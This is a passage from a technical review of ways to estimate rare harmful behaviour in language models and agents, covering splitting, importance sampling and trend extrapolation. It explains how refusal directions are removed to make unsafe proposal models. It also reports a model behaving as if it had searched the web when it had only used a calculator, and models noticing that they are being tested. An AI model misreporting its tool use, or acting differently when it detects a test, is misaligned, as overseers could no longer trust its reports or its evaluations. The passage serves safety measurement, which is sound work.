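At η = 10⁻³, the first factor is 999, so the estimate doubles if ordinary texts score high only a thousandth as often as attackers' texts. The next table gives each ruler's average error and Cohen's d, a standard measure of how far apart two groups' average scores are.

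| Ruler | Average error | Separation (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 2.6% | 1.51 |
| Line between the two averages | 2.8% | 1.53 |
| Fisher discriminant | 17% | 1.62 |
| Mahalanobis distance to the failures | 57% | 0.00 |
| Logistic regression | 115% | 1.73 |
| Line between the averages, rotated by 90° | about 4,000% | 0.20 |

Logistic regression separated the groups best on average but had an error of 115%. The rotated line was the most accurate score in an earlier test on images of handwritten digits, so a score that works in one domain can fail badly in another.

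The paper recommends choosing a ruler with a divergence that can be used without knowing the true probability and gives most weight to scores common among normal texts but rare among failures. The divergence's ranking of the six rulers had a correlation of 0.83 with their actual accuracy, but with so few rulers the 95% interval runs from 0 to 1.

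## Can splitting be used on agents?

Splitting is valid for agents in principle, but as of October 2026 there seems to be no published experiment that uses it to estimate a rare probability for a language-model agent. Some harmful acts by agents leave a trace that a program can check, such as a missing file, so a tester doesn't always need a harm classifier. But copying an agent partway through a task is harder than copying a text response, because the copy must also reproduce the agent's changes to files, the programs it has started and its contact with services.

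### The probability of an episode

An episode is a series of turns. In each turn, the model reads the task and everything that has happened so far, then writes an output, which may include a tool call such as a shell command. The environment carries out the call, changes its state and returns a result. A reply from a user also counts as a result. The episode ends when the agent stops or reaches a turn limit.

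Let x be the task and s_0 the environment's starting state. In turn t, the model reads the history h_t and writes a_t, and the environment returns o_t and moves to state s_t. The probability of a whole episode is

μ(x, s_0) × ∏ m(a_t | h_t) · e(o_t, s_t | s_{t−1}, a_t).

Here μ is the distribution of tasks, users and starting states, m is the model with its decoding settings, and e is the environment. The probability to be estimated is the sum of this expression over all episodes in which the event occurs. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (2026) uses a similar definition for a single prompt, so it has no μ. It looks for unsafe episodes by searching instead of sampling, and ignores those far less likely than a typical episode of the same length. This could miss a danger spread over a great many very unlikely episodes.

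The choice of μ and e can matter as much as the model. If 1% of tasks involve a database and an agent deletes it in one in 1,000 of those, the episode probability is 10⁻⁵. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) note in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour, so a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) whose tools never fail would miss these cases.

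### Copying an episode between turns

Suppose an agent has just received a tool result and the program needs five copies of the episode. It would take four steps:

1. Pause the episode before the model begins its next output, and freeze any commands still running in the background.
2. Save the conversation, the files, the memory of every running process, the clock, any pending timers, the agent's permissions and the state of the random number generators.
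3. Make five copies, each in its own sandbox and with a fifth of the original's weight.
4. Give each copy fresh random numbers for future draws, and let it continue.

López and Azarbahram (2026) apply splitting to simulated wireless networks in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks*. They require a simulator that can resume from a saved intermediate state and use fresh randomness for each restart.

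When a run is split, every copy must keep the random choices the environment has already made, but future draws should differ between copies. For example, if a random draw at the start made a backup file corrupt, the file must stay corrupt in every copy. Drawing again would change the odds, because the history may already contain evidence about the backup. If the copies all kept the same random number generator state for future draws, the estimate would still be unbiased, but their tool results would be more alike and the estimate noisier.

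A transcript doesn't contain enough information to restore an episode. It might record that the agent started moving data to a new server, but not how much had moved or when the agent's login would expire. Replaying the recorded commands may also give different results, for instance if a test depends on timing.

Hidden details can also matter for the guiding score. In *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting*, Dengler, Budde and colleagues (2025) study systems that fail only when several timers take an unusual combination of values. A score that ignores the timers is not a reliable measure of how close such a system is to failure. Similarly, two agent episodes might have identical files and transcripts, but the next automatic backup might be due in two minutes in one and two hours in the other.

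### What existing tools can restore

Software built for other purposes can already save and copy agents. *DeltaBox* (2026) saves an agent's files and processes and can restore a recent checkpoint in a few milliseconds. It takes the checkpoint while the agent is waiting for the model's response, and keeps the connection to the model outside the sandbox. A splitting program would have to request a separate response for each copy, because copies that received the same pending response would stay identical for another turn.

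*Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents and controlling their permissions, saves an agent's processes, messages and tool information in a checkpoint, but not the state of outside services. When it copies an agent, it removes expired and limited-use permissions and discards pending actions. This is sensible for security, but it would bias splitting. For example, if deleting a database required a single-use permission that the original agent held, none of the copies could delete it.

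Live services cannot be copied. If the agent has emailed a customer, fifty copies of the episode cannot each receive an independent reply from that one person. If the copies share a live database, a deletion by one copy changes what the others find. Restoring an earlier state of the program does not reverse a payment. Williams and colleagues also warn that an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

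The alternative is to simulate the outside world. López and Azarbahram show that splitting can run on a learned model of a network in place of the original simulator. For an agent, a second language model could simulate the tools' responses. Most of the simulation's state would be text, which is easy to copy, but the resulting estimate would be for the simulated world.

Even in a simulator, it is hard to verify that a restored state is exact. Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, modified a household robot simulator so that it could branch. At one early decision in an episode, their program compared up to three actions by running four continuations of each from a reconstructed state. They say the experiment does not certify exact restoration. Their standard method completed 96 of 172 tasks in the original simulator and 101 in the modified one. Chance could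 explain this difference, but 172 tasks are too few to rule out a small change in the robot's behaviour.

### Which theory still applies?

An agent's next action can depend on anything in its history. Weighted Ensemble, the method that Liu and colleagues used on responses, still works in this case. Zhang, Jasnow and Zuckerman (2008) prove in *The "weighted ensemble" path sampling method is statistically exact* that it doesn't need a Markov process (one whose future depends only on its present state). As with partly written responses, each copy inherits its parent's full history and a share of its weight.

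One test of Weighted Ensemble uses a random walk that avoids places it has visited before, so each step depends on the whole path. The walk starts near one wall, and the test estimates how often it reaches a distant wall before the near one. Weighted Ensemble gave 10.865% ± 0.015%, and direct simulation gave 10.854% ± 0.004%. An 11% event is not rare, so this tests the method's correctness but not its efficiency.

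The proof holds only if every copy continues with the correct conditional distribution. Copies of an agent violate this condition if they lose permissions, interfere with each other or restart with a different clock. The resulting errors can multiply. If each restoration makes the next stage 20% less likely to be reached, the estimate is 36% too low after two restorations and about a ninth of the true value after ten. Adding levels would therefore increase the bias in this case, although it usually reduces the random error.

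### A coding agent and a database

A hypothetical coding agent fixes bugs in a sandbox containing a realistic copy of a company's main database. The event is that the database's tables disappear during the episode without the user asking for it. A program can check for the tables after every turn, so no classifier is needed. Each episode lasts 40 turns unless the agent deletes the tables first.

We choose three stages that the program can observe and run 1,000 episodes or continuations at each. The probabilities are invented. Suppose agents that reach the stages do so at turns 15, 20 and 28 on average.

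| Stage | Probability, given the previous stage | Expected number out of 1,000 | Turns used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the file containing the database password | 0.02 | 20 | 39,500 |
| Opens a connection that can change the data | 0.05 | 50 | 24,000 |
| Deletes the tables | 0.01 | 10 | 19,880 |

At the first stage, 980 episodes run for all 40 turns and 20 stop at about turn 15, for a total of 39,500 turns. The program saves these 20 episodes as checkpoints and draws 1,000 copies from them. Each copy then runs until it opens a connection or reaches turn 40, and the last stage works the same way. The estimated probability is 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵, and the three stages take 83,380 turns in total.

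If the stages were independent, their squared relative errors would add up to about 0.049 + 0.019 + 0.099 = 0.167, which is a relative error of about 41%. Direct sampling would need about 600,000 episodes, or 24 million turns, to match that error. But the 1,000 runs in the second stage descend from only about 20 episodes, so the real error could be much larger.

More than half of the squared error comes from the last stage. Another 1,000 runs there would reduce the overall error to about 34% and take 19,880 more turns. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (López, 2026) automates this by continuing each stage until enough runs have succeeded. Choosing when to stop based on the results introduces a small bias.

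### A route that skips the stages

Suppose the agent can also delete the tables by accident. It runs the project's tests, and a clean-up script then deletes the database specified in the settings file, which happens to be the main one. The agent never reads the password or opens a connection itself. If this also has probability 10⁻⁵, the true total probability of deletion is 2 × 10⁻⁵.

If the program counts only deletions that follow the first two stages, its estimate is half the true value, however many episodes it runs. It can remove this bias by checking every first-stage episode for missing tables and adding 1/1,000 to the estimate for each accidental deletion. But splitting then doesn't help estimate the accidental route. About 99% of runs would contain no accidental deletion and still give estimates around 10⁻⁵. The remaining 1% would give estimates of about 10⁻³, fifty times too high.

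The relative error of the combined estimate is about 500%. Direct sampling with the same number of turns would have an error of about 490%, so splitting no longer has any advantage. Repeating the run may not reveal the problem, because ten runs would have a 90% chance of all missing the accidental route and giving estimates near 10⁻⁵.

The remedy is to give the second route its own stage. Suppose the settings file names the main database in 1% of episodes, and the agent runs the clean-up script in one in 1,000 of those. The program could save episodes at the point where the wrong setting appears and run 1,000 continuations from them. The overall error would then fall to just under 60%. However, the tester has to know about the route in advance. A stage based on the environment, such as any program gaining the ability to delete the tables, would cover more routes than one based on the agent's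 actions.

### What researchers have tested on agents

The closest published experiments use the milestone method, which Phuong and colleagues proposed in 2024. The tester divides a task into ordered milestones, prepares a starting state for each one, runs the agent several times from each state and multiplies the success rates. This resembles splitting, except that the agent starts from states the tester prepared rather than states the agent reached itself. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) found in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that the method had lower variance than direct sampling but underestimated the true success rate on many realistic tasks. They attribute the underestimates to the method's restrictive assumptions.

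*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how prepared states can mislead. Suppose a hidden factor, present in a fraction r of episodes, makes the agent pass every milestone, and without it the agent passes none. Testing two milestones separately from fresh states would give a success rate of r for each, and multiplying these rates would give r². The true probability of passing both is r, because an agent that passes the first is certain to pass the second. With r = 0.01, the product is a hundred times too low. Splitting would give the right answer if its checkpoints preserved the hidden factor, since every copy would then pass the second milestone.

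The number of attempts also matters. In one of Phuong and colleagues' tasks, two Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts an agent with this record could make while its chance of completing the task stayed below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. They found that it could make 185 if every failure sends it back to the start, but only ten if it keeps its progress. Both figures assume that success rates from prepared states are at least as high as those in real use, which the test cannot check. Splitting on whole episodes doesn't need a separate rule for failures, because the simulated agent retries within the episode.

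*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses a copying step much like the one in splitting. It runs many agent episodes in parallel, weights the unfinished ones and resamples them in proportion to their weights. The method is meant to make an agent behave like a better-trained one, so the paper's results don't show whether the approach can measure rare failures. *SCARCE* covers multi-turn conversations, but its target is the probability of a violation per turn, not per episode.

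### Direct estimation from real use

Tests on real conversations can supply a realistic distribution of tasks, which a hand-built sandbox lacks. Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, took conversations from earlier ChatGPT deployments, removed everything after a randomly chosen user message and had a new model write the next response. They then measured how often these responses showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. This is direct Monte Carlo for the joint probability, with real conversations as the prompt distribution. It covers only the next response, not the rest of the conversation.

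Across three releases, predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. For GPT-5.4, the largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the real one. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

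Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. GPT-5.5 redid the last turn of each session while GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. The simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool results and read-only versions of network services. Another GPT-5.4 model then tried to tell the real sessions from the simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them. Guessing would give 50%. This suggests that ordinary tool results can be simulated realistically, but rare ones could still be wrong without affecting the score much.

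Realistic sessions also make it harder for a model to notice that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify sessions, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was close to that for real ones. An agent that recognises a sandbox may behave differently there, and splitting would then measure the wrong behaviour.

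Like other direct sampling, deployment simulation can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%. Even if a behaviour never appeared in 120,000 agent sessions, the 95% upper limit on its probability would be about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for the oversampling, but warn that old conversations may not reveal dangers that come from a new model's abilities.

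A tester could combine the two methods by starting with real coding sessions, simulating the tools, and copying sessions that reach a dangerous stage. The parts exist, but the combination appears to be untested. It would still miss dangerous tasks that were absent from the starting sessions. Splitting also reduces only sampling error, so an error like the 21-fold one for calculator hacking would remain however many copies the program ran.

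## When do importance sampling and extrapolation work better?

Importance sampling, unlike splitting, changes the model to make the event common, then corrects the estimate for that change. Extrapolation measures failures in conditions where they are common and extends the trend to conditions where they are rare.

Importance sampling and extrapolation can both work where splitting cannot. In the earlier example where only the last token mattered, copying prefixes did worse than direct sampling. Importance sampling in that example can raise the dangerous token's probability from 5 × 10⁻⁴ to one half and give each dangerous response a weight of 0.001. With 1,000 samples, the relative error is then about 3%, compared with 141% for direct sampling.

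### Weights over a sequence of tokens

Write p(y) for the probability that the model under test gives response y to a fixed prompt. The proposal, here meaning the altered model that writes the samples, gives it probability q(y). The probability of an event E is

P(E) = Σ_y p(y) · 1{y ∈ E} = Σ_y q(y) · [p(y)/q(y)] · 1{y ∈ E}.

The second sum is an average over responses drawn from q. Both models write one token at a time, so the estimate from N responses is

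p̂ = (1/N) Σ_i 1{y_i ∈ E} · ∏_t p(y_{i,t} | y_{i,<t}) / q(y_{i,t} | y_{i,<t}).

The importance sampling estimate is unbiased if q can produce every event response that p can. The probabilities under p must also reflect the decoding settings that define the event, such as temperature.

Suppose a model starts to comply with a harmful request with probability 0.001 and, once it has started, gives a dangerous answer with probability 0.1, so P(E) = 10⁻⁴. The proposal raises both probabilities to 0.5. A quarter of its responses are then dangerous, and each of these has a weight of (0.001/0.5) × (0.1/0.5) = 4 × 10⁻⁴. The estimate therefore averages 0.25 × 4 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁴, which equals P(E). With 500 samples, the relative error is about 8%, compared with about 450% for direct sampling.

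Real responses have far more than two uncertain tokens, and small differences between p and q multiply across them. If p exceeds q by a factor of 1.05 at each of 200 tokens, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is a common measure of how much uneven weights degrade the estimate. If one of 100 responses has a weight of 17,000 and the others have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is about 1.01, so the estimate depends almost entirely on one response.

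Very large or very small weights do no harm if all event responses have similar ones. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* gives a formula for the variance that separates the two things that matter. In slightly different notation, the squared relative error is

(1 − r + D) / (rN),

where r is the probability of the event under the proposal and D is the relative variance of the weights among event responses. A good proposal makes r large and keeps D small. These aims conflict, because pushing a model harder towards an event tends to favour some versions of the event over others.

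### Unsafe versions of the model under test

LMTailRisk, the method of Angell and colleagues, builds its proposal from the model's own tendency to refuse. The program averages the model's activations on 128 harmful prompts and on 128 harmless ones, and takes the difference as a candidate "refusal direction". It tries different layers and token positions and keeps the direction whose removal best stops the model refusing. While the proposal writes, the program removes part of this direction from every layer:

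h′ = h − λ r (r · h),

where h is the activation, r here is the refusal direction with length 1, and λ between 0 and 1 sets how much to remove. This needs no training.

Two further settings keep the proposal close to the original model. One mixes the two models' probabilities at each token. The other switches back to the original model after a chosen number of tokens, so every later ratio is exactly 1. If the ratio is 1.05 per token, switching back after 20 tokens gives a weight of 2.7, compared with 17,000 over 200 tokens. Switching back early suits harmful requests, because the opening words of the response often determine whether the model complies.

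Mixing the models at each token can still produce very large weights. If half of each token's probability comes from the original model, no single ratio can exceed 2, but the product over 200 tokens can reach 10⁶⁰. Choosing between the models once per response is safer. If the program draws a tenth of its responses entirely from the original model and uses the mixture as q, no weight can exceed 10. The estimate is then at worst about as noisy as direct sampling with a tenth as many samples.

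To choose the settings, the program tries many random combinations on a tenth of the queries and generates responses with each. It picks the combination that gives the highest weighted average log-probability to the harmful responses it found, then uses that combination as the proposal for all queries.

Angell and colleagues tested this method on the five models and 313 requests from their repeated-sampling experiment, comparing 1,000 proposal samples per request with 10,000 direct ones. They also measured sycophancy and hallucination in two models, using 20 leading but harmless questions for each. They report that importance sampling matched direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 10⁻⁴. The advantage was largest for the rarest behaviours.

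The reference values are unreliable at low probabilities. At 10⁻⁴, 10,000 direct samples contain one harmful response on average, and an estimate based on one harmful response has a 95% interval from about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴. The comparison also excludes requests for which direct sampling found no harmful responses. A request with a true probability of 10⁻⁵ has about a 10% chance of being included, and if it is, its reference value is at least ten times too high. The experiment therefore supports the saving much better at probabilities of 10⁻³ and above than at 10⁻⁴.

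Some published estimates are much lower. For one request about making someone feel inferior, the estimated probability of a harmful response from Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹², compared with 1.5 × 10⁻³ for the most harmful of 25 rewordings. Direct sampling supports the higher figures. Angell and colleagues drew 100 responses to each of 100 requests. The share of requests with at least one harmful response rose from 5% for the original wording to 31% for the worst rewording with Phi-4, and from 11% to 61% with Llama-3.1-8B. No direct test could confirm the estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹², which would also result if the proposal missed the main way that Phi-4 fails.

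That kind of miss is the main danger of using an unsafe model as the proposal. Suppose the original model gives dangerous instructions openly with probability 10⁻⁸ and inside a story with probability 10⁻⁴. The unsafe model gives them openly half the time, so it rarely uses a story, only once in 100,000 responses. In a run of 1,000 responses from the unsafe model, about 500 give the instructions openly, each with a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁸. In 99% of runs, no response gives them in a story, and the estimate is about 10⁻⁸, ten thousand times too low. The other 1% of runs give about 10⁻², a hundred times too high. The average over all runs is correct, but a typical run contains hundreds of failures with equal weights, so its effective sample size does not reveal the error.

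### Training a proposal without examples

LMTailRisk needs harmful responses to choose its settings. *Iterative Unalignment* avoids this by training the proposal on a substitute for the event. The proposal is the original model plus a small set of trainable changes to its weights, using a technique called LoRA. The training objective for a batch of B responses is

(1/B) Σ_i [S(y_i) − λ R(y_i)].

S is a surrogate, a differentiable score that rises as the event becomes more likely. If the event is that a certain word appears, S can be the word's log-probability averaged over positions. R is a penalty that adds up how far the proposal's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's. It covers the whole vocabulary at every position, not only the sampled tokens.

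The program adjusts λ during training. If the effective sample size divided by the number of samples falls below a target, the program raises λ to hold the proposal closer to the original model. The target is 0.005 over the whole batch until a tenth of the responses show the event. After that, it is 0.1 over only the responses that show the event. Each proposal trains for 300 steps of 128 responses. The program then freezes the proposal and draws fresh samples from it for the estimate.

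The experiments used GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (2.6 billion). They covered 319 events in three families: a chosen token appearing in the response, three tokens appearing in a set order or in any order, and a simple profanity classifier scoring the response above a threshold. The table shows how many samples each method needed for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the reference value. The single-token row gives geometric means over ten events. The last column includes training time, and its profanity entries are calculated from the paper's reported running times.

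| Event | Probability | Direct samples | Proposal samples | Saving in samples | Saving with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, 50-token responses, GPT-2 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | about 84,000× | 949× |
| "the", "was", "connect" in order, GPT-2 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 2,090× | 35× |
| The same tokens in any order, GPT-2 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 196× | 11× |
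| Profanity, 10-token responses, GPT-2 | 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 34,900 | 64 | 545× | below 1× |
| Profanity, 10-token responses, Gemma-2 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 47,300 | 384 | 123× | below 1× |

The savings for single tokens are far larger than any that splitting has shown on language models, and they persist as responses grow from 10 to 50 tokens. But training on GPT-2 takes about as long as drawing 46,000 direct samples, so it saves time only for sufficiently rare events. For the ordered tokens, the probability had to be below about 4 × 10⁻⁵. The profanity events, the only ones defined by a classifier, were too common for training to save time at this accuracy.

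Single-token events also have an easier solution. At each position, the model assigns a probability to the target token coming next. Summing these probabilities up to the token's first appearance, then averaging the sums over ordinary responses, gives an unbiased estimate even if the token never appears. The paper uses this calculation for its reference values. For a token with probability 4 × 10⁻⁹, about a million responses gave a relative error of 0.74%, which implies an error of about 66% from 128 responses without any training. A trained proposal with 128 samples had a typical 95th-percentile error of 1.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 15, on events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷. Single-token events are good for checking a method because this simpler calculation gives the answer, but it also makes importance sampling unnecessary for measuring them.

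A harmful answer has no single target word, so the result depends on the surrogate. In a small test, a proposal trained on the token "connect" became less accurate when the event also included other tokens. The paper argues that a surrogate should cover the whole event, even if it also covers much outside it. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes files, a surrogate could reward every delete command, including attempts without permission. If it rewarded only one form of the command, the other forms would have huge importance weights.

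The effective sample size cannot reveal this, as the paper acknowledges. If the ratio of effective to actual sample size is 0.1 among event responses, D is 9. If 30% of the proposal's responses also show the event, the formula gives an error of about 50% with 128 samples. The actual errors were much larger, which suggests that the training batches often missed the largest weights.

### Changing the prompts instead

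Importance sampling is easier when the randomness comes from a prompt with a few known parts. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, study rare mistakes on school mathematics problems. Each of nine templates has blanks for names and numbers, which can be filled in about 100,000 equally likely ways. The model answers each problem several times, and the rare event is a wrong majority answer. Its probability is taken jointly over prompts and responses.

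The failures cluster on a few inputs. One template gives the ratio of teaspoons of sugar to cups of water, and 86% of the failures by Qwen2.5-Math-7B occurred when the number for water was 1. In those cases, the model often converted a cup into 16 teaspoons, which the problem didn't ask for. On another template, 82% of the failures by gpt-oss-20b occurred when a fraction was 2/7.

The program finds such clusters with the cross-entropy method:

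1. Start with every value of every blank equally likely.
2. Draw a set of problems and record which ones the model gets wrong.
3. Weight each failure by its original probability divided by its current one.
4. Move each value's probability towards its share of the weighted failures.
5. Repeat, then use the final distribution as the proposal and estimate the failure rate by importance sampling.

When importance sampling changes only the prompt distribution, the model generates its answers as usual, so their probabilities cancel. The importance weight then involves a few blanks in the prompt instead of hundreds of tokens. The tester needs neither the model's parameters nor its token probabilities, so the method works on commercial models.

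The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a template where it often miscalculated 35 × 43. Savings can be this large because failures cluster on particular pairs of numbers. Favouring a single value that accounted for 82% of the failures but only 2% of the inputs would give a saving of only about 3.3-fold, because the remaining 18% of failures would still take many samples to measure.

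The title of Kim and colleagues' paper refers to 99.999% accuracy, a failure rate of 10⁻⁵, but most of the measured failure rates were higher. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.025% of problems and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 0.061%. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and template with too few failures for a reliable estimate. The proposal doesn't change after a round with no failures, so the method is direct sampling until it finds its first failure. With a failure rate of 10⁻⁶, there is a 99% chance that ten rounds of 1,000 problems will contain no failures.

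A template also needs someone to write down a finite list of blanks, and ordinary requests to an assistant have no such list. A distribution that treats the blanks independently also cannot represent every cluster of failures. For example, if a model fails on 35 × 43 and 17 × 29, making all four numbers more likely also makes 35 × 29 and 17 × 43 more likely, and the model may answer those correctly.

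### Extending a trend across queries

Jones and colleagues forecast the most dangerous query in a large deployment from a much smaller test. They measure each test query's elicitation probability (its fixed-prompt probability) and extend the trend in the highest values.

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. The method assumes that a plot of −ln(−ln Q(n)) against ln n is a straight line for large n, which is equivalent to

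−ln Q(n) = C · n^(−k)

for constants C and k. Extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in random samples, gives a reason to expect this for many distributions but not for all. The program fits the line to the ten highest values in the test.

Suppose that one query in 100 exceeds 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 exceeds 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each further factor of ten, it is 2.67 for one query in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000, so the forecasts are about 0.002 and 0.017. Small errors in the test can change the forecasts a lot. If the second measurement had been 10^(−4.5), the last forecast would be 0.003, nearly six times lower.

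Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then made forecasts for four Claude models from 100 to 1,000 queries. The forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 queries were within a factor of ten of the true maximum 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the worst 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores were too low 72% of the time.

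Most of these tests measured a proxy for harm, such as the probability of one fixed sentence about making chlorine gas. This probability can be computed in a single pass of the model, but a real answer could be worded in many other ways. Angell and colleagues suggest using their importance sampling estimates instead. In their own test, they took 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests, estimated the probability of harm for 30% of them, and predicted the worst of the remaining 70% reasonably well. The split was random, so most requests in the 70% probably closely resembled some in the 30%.

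The forecast fails if the dangerous queries don't follow the trend it extrapolates. Suppose one query in 50,000 uses a trick that works half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has only a 2% chance of including such a query, and if it doesn't, the ten highest values contain no information about the trick. The method also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, which is hard to ensure when users change their approach after a refusal.

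### Extending a trend across models

Another approach keeps the prompt fixed and changes the model gradually. The program takes a safety-trained model and a version with its refusal direction removed, and chooses tokens from the mixed logits

α · (original logits) + (1 − α) · (unsafe logits).

At α = 0 the model is the unsafe version, and at α = 1 it is the original. The tester measures the rate of harmful responses at values of α where they are common, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, and extends the line to α = 1. If the rate is 0.3 at α = 0.5 and 0.03 at α = 0.7, it falls tenfold for every 0.2 increase in α, so the forecast for the original model is about 0.001.

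Researchers took harmful prompts that Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times in a row and tested how well different methods could pick out the ones that would produce at least one harmful response in 100,000 attempts. Extrapolation did as well as direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer responses. It also beat importance sampling, although that comparison used the unsafe version of the model directly as the proposal, without the tuning in LMTailRisk. This sorting test doesn't show whether the estimated probabilities are right, since the score would be the same if every estimate were a hundred times too low.

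The straight line was observed for this model and these prompts, and the story example shows how it could fail. Suppose a single token determined whether the model answered openly, told a story or refused. The rate of open failures would then fall from one half at α = 0 to 10⁻⁸ at α = 1. With 100 responses at each value of α, the tester could measure rates down to about 1%, and nearly all failures in that range would be open ones. Extending the line to α = 1 would give an estimate of about 10⁻⁸, although dangerous stories would keep the true rate at about 10⁻⁴. Mixing in the unsafe model would therefore hide the dangerous stories, which importance sampling would also miss.

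### How they compare with splitting

The table compares the methods for measuring responses to a fixed prompt. Its extrapolation column refers to mixed models, because forecasts across queries estimate a different quantity.

| | Importance sampling | Extrapolation across models | Splitting during generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Token probabilities from both models, and usually the weights | Logits from both models at every token | A way to continue a given prefix, and a guiding score |
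| Preparation | Build or train a proposal | Obtain a less safe version | None, unless the guide needs training |
| Long responses | Token ratios multiply | No weights, but the trend may bend | No token ratios, but copies share ancestors |
| Several kinds of failure | Misses those that the proposal rarely writes | Misses those that are rare where it measures | Misses those whose early prefixes are rare or score low |
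| A new event | Unbiased on old samples, often very noisy | Grade the old responses again and refit | Unbiased on old samples, best for related events |
| No failure seen yet | Needs a surrogate or a known way to weaken safety | Needs failures in the mixed models | Needs a guide that rises before the event |

Only a few of these entries have experimental support. In Liu and colleagues' tests, described earlier, Weighted Ensemble was more accurate than LMTailRisk and better at reusing samples for a lower threshold. The limits on access follow from how the methods work. The entries on several kinds of failure come mainly from theory and made-up examples, because no one has yet planted a hidden second failure of known probability in a language model and compared all three methods on it.

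*Iterative Unalignment* compares its trained proposal with the Markov chain method of Dorman and colleagues on five tokens. Between 17% and 62% of the proposal's responses showed the event for each token, but the chains found no events for the three tokens with probabilities below 10⁻⁵. The paper used the same mild tilts for every token, which raised the frequency at most sixfold where the chains found events, so stronger tilts or levels might have done better. A version of twisted sequential Monte Carlo that looked two tokens ahead, with no learned twist function, was slightly less efficient than direct sampling on ten tokens. Neither experiment tested splitting with levels or Weighted Ensemble.

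For agents, the choice between importance sampling and splitting may depend on the number of tokens. Angell and colleagues propose extending importance sampling to agents but haven't tested it. User replies and tool results follow the same distribution whichever model is acting, so their probabilities cancel and only the agent's own tokens contribute to the weight. If the agent writes 200 tokens in each of 40 turns, that is 8,000 tokens, and a probability ratio of 1.001 at each one gives a weight of about 3,000. To avoid such large weights, the proposal would have to change the agent's behaviour at only a few points, which requires knowing where failures begin. Splitting avoids the product of ratios, but it requires saving the environment's state and defining stages that the tester can observe.

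Importance sampling works better than splitting when responses are fairly short and the tester has the model's weights and a reliable way to produce the event in all its main forms. Splitting works better when failures develop gradually and nobody knows how to provoke them. Extrapolation needs the fewest samples when it works, but it is the only one of the three methods that can be wrong on average no matter how many samples the tester draws.

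### Using them together

Splitting can also use an altered sampler, drawing each token from a proposal q instead of the model's distribution p and multiplying the particle's weight by p/q. The binning and copying work as in Weighted Ensemble, and the estimate is still unbiased because the weights correct for the changed tokens. Copying also evens out the weights within each bin, so they spread apart less over a long response. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo combines an altered sampler with copying in much the same way.

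A simpler version would use LMTailRisk's switch as a checkpoint. An unsafe model would write the first 20 tokens, and the original model would write the rest with ordinary splitting. Each weight would need only 20 ratios, and splitting would handle harm that develops later. For the joint probability, the cross-entropy method could choose the prompts and splitting could handle the responses. Both combinations are valid in theory but appear to be untested.

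Splitting could also supply the harmful examples that LMTailRisk needs for choosing its settings. The tester would run splitting once, use the final responses to choose a proposal, and draw new samples from it for the estimate. If splitting had found both open failures and dangerous stories, the tester could choose a proposal that produces both.

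## How can an estimate be checked when direct sampling cannot reach the event?

An unbiased estimator can still return zero most of the time. If the true probability is p, an estimator that returns zero in 90% of runs and 10p in the rest is unbiased, because its average is p. Repeating it a few times may not help, since there is a 59% chance that five runs all return zero, in which case their standard error is also zero.

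Splitting estimates are skewed in the same direction, though usually less severely. According to Bréhier and colleagues, in the ideal case the ratio of the estimate to the true value roughly follows a log-normal distribution with median e^(−σ²/2), where σ² = −ln p / N and N is the number of particles. For p = 10⁻⁹, a typical run with ten particles gives about a third of the true value, while one with 1,000 particles falls about 1% short.

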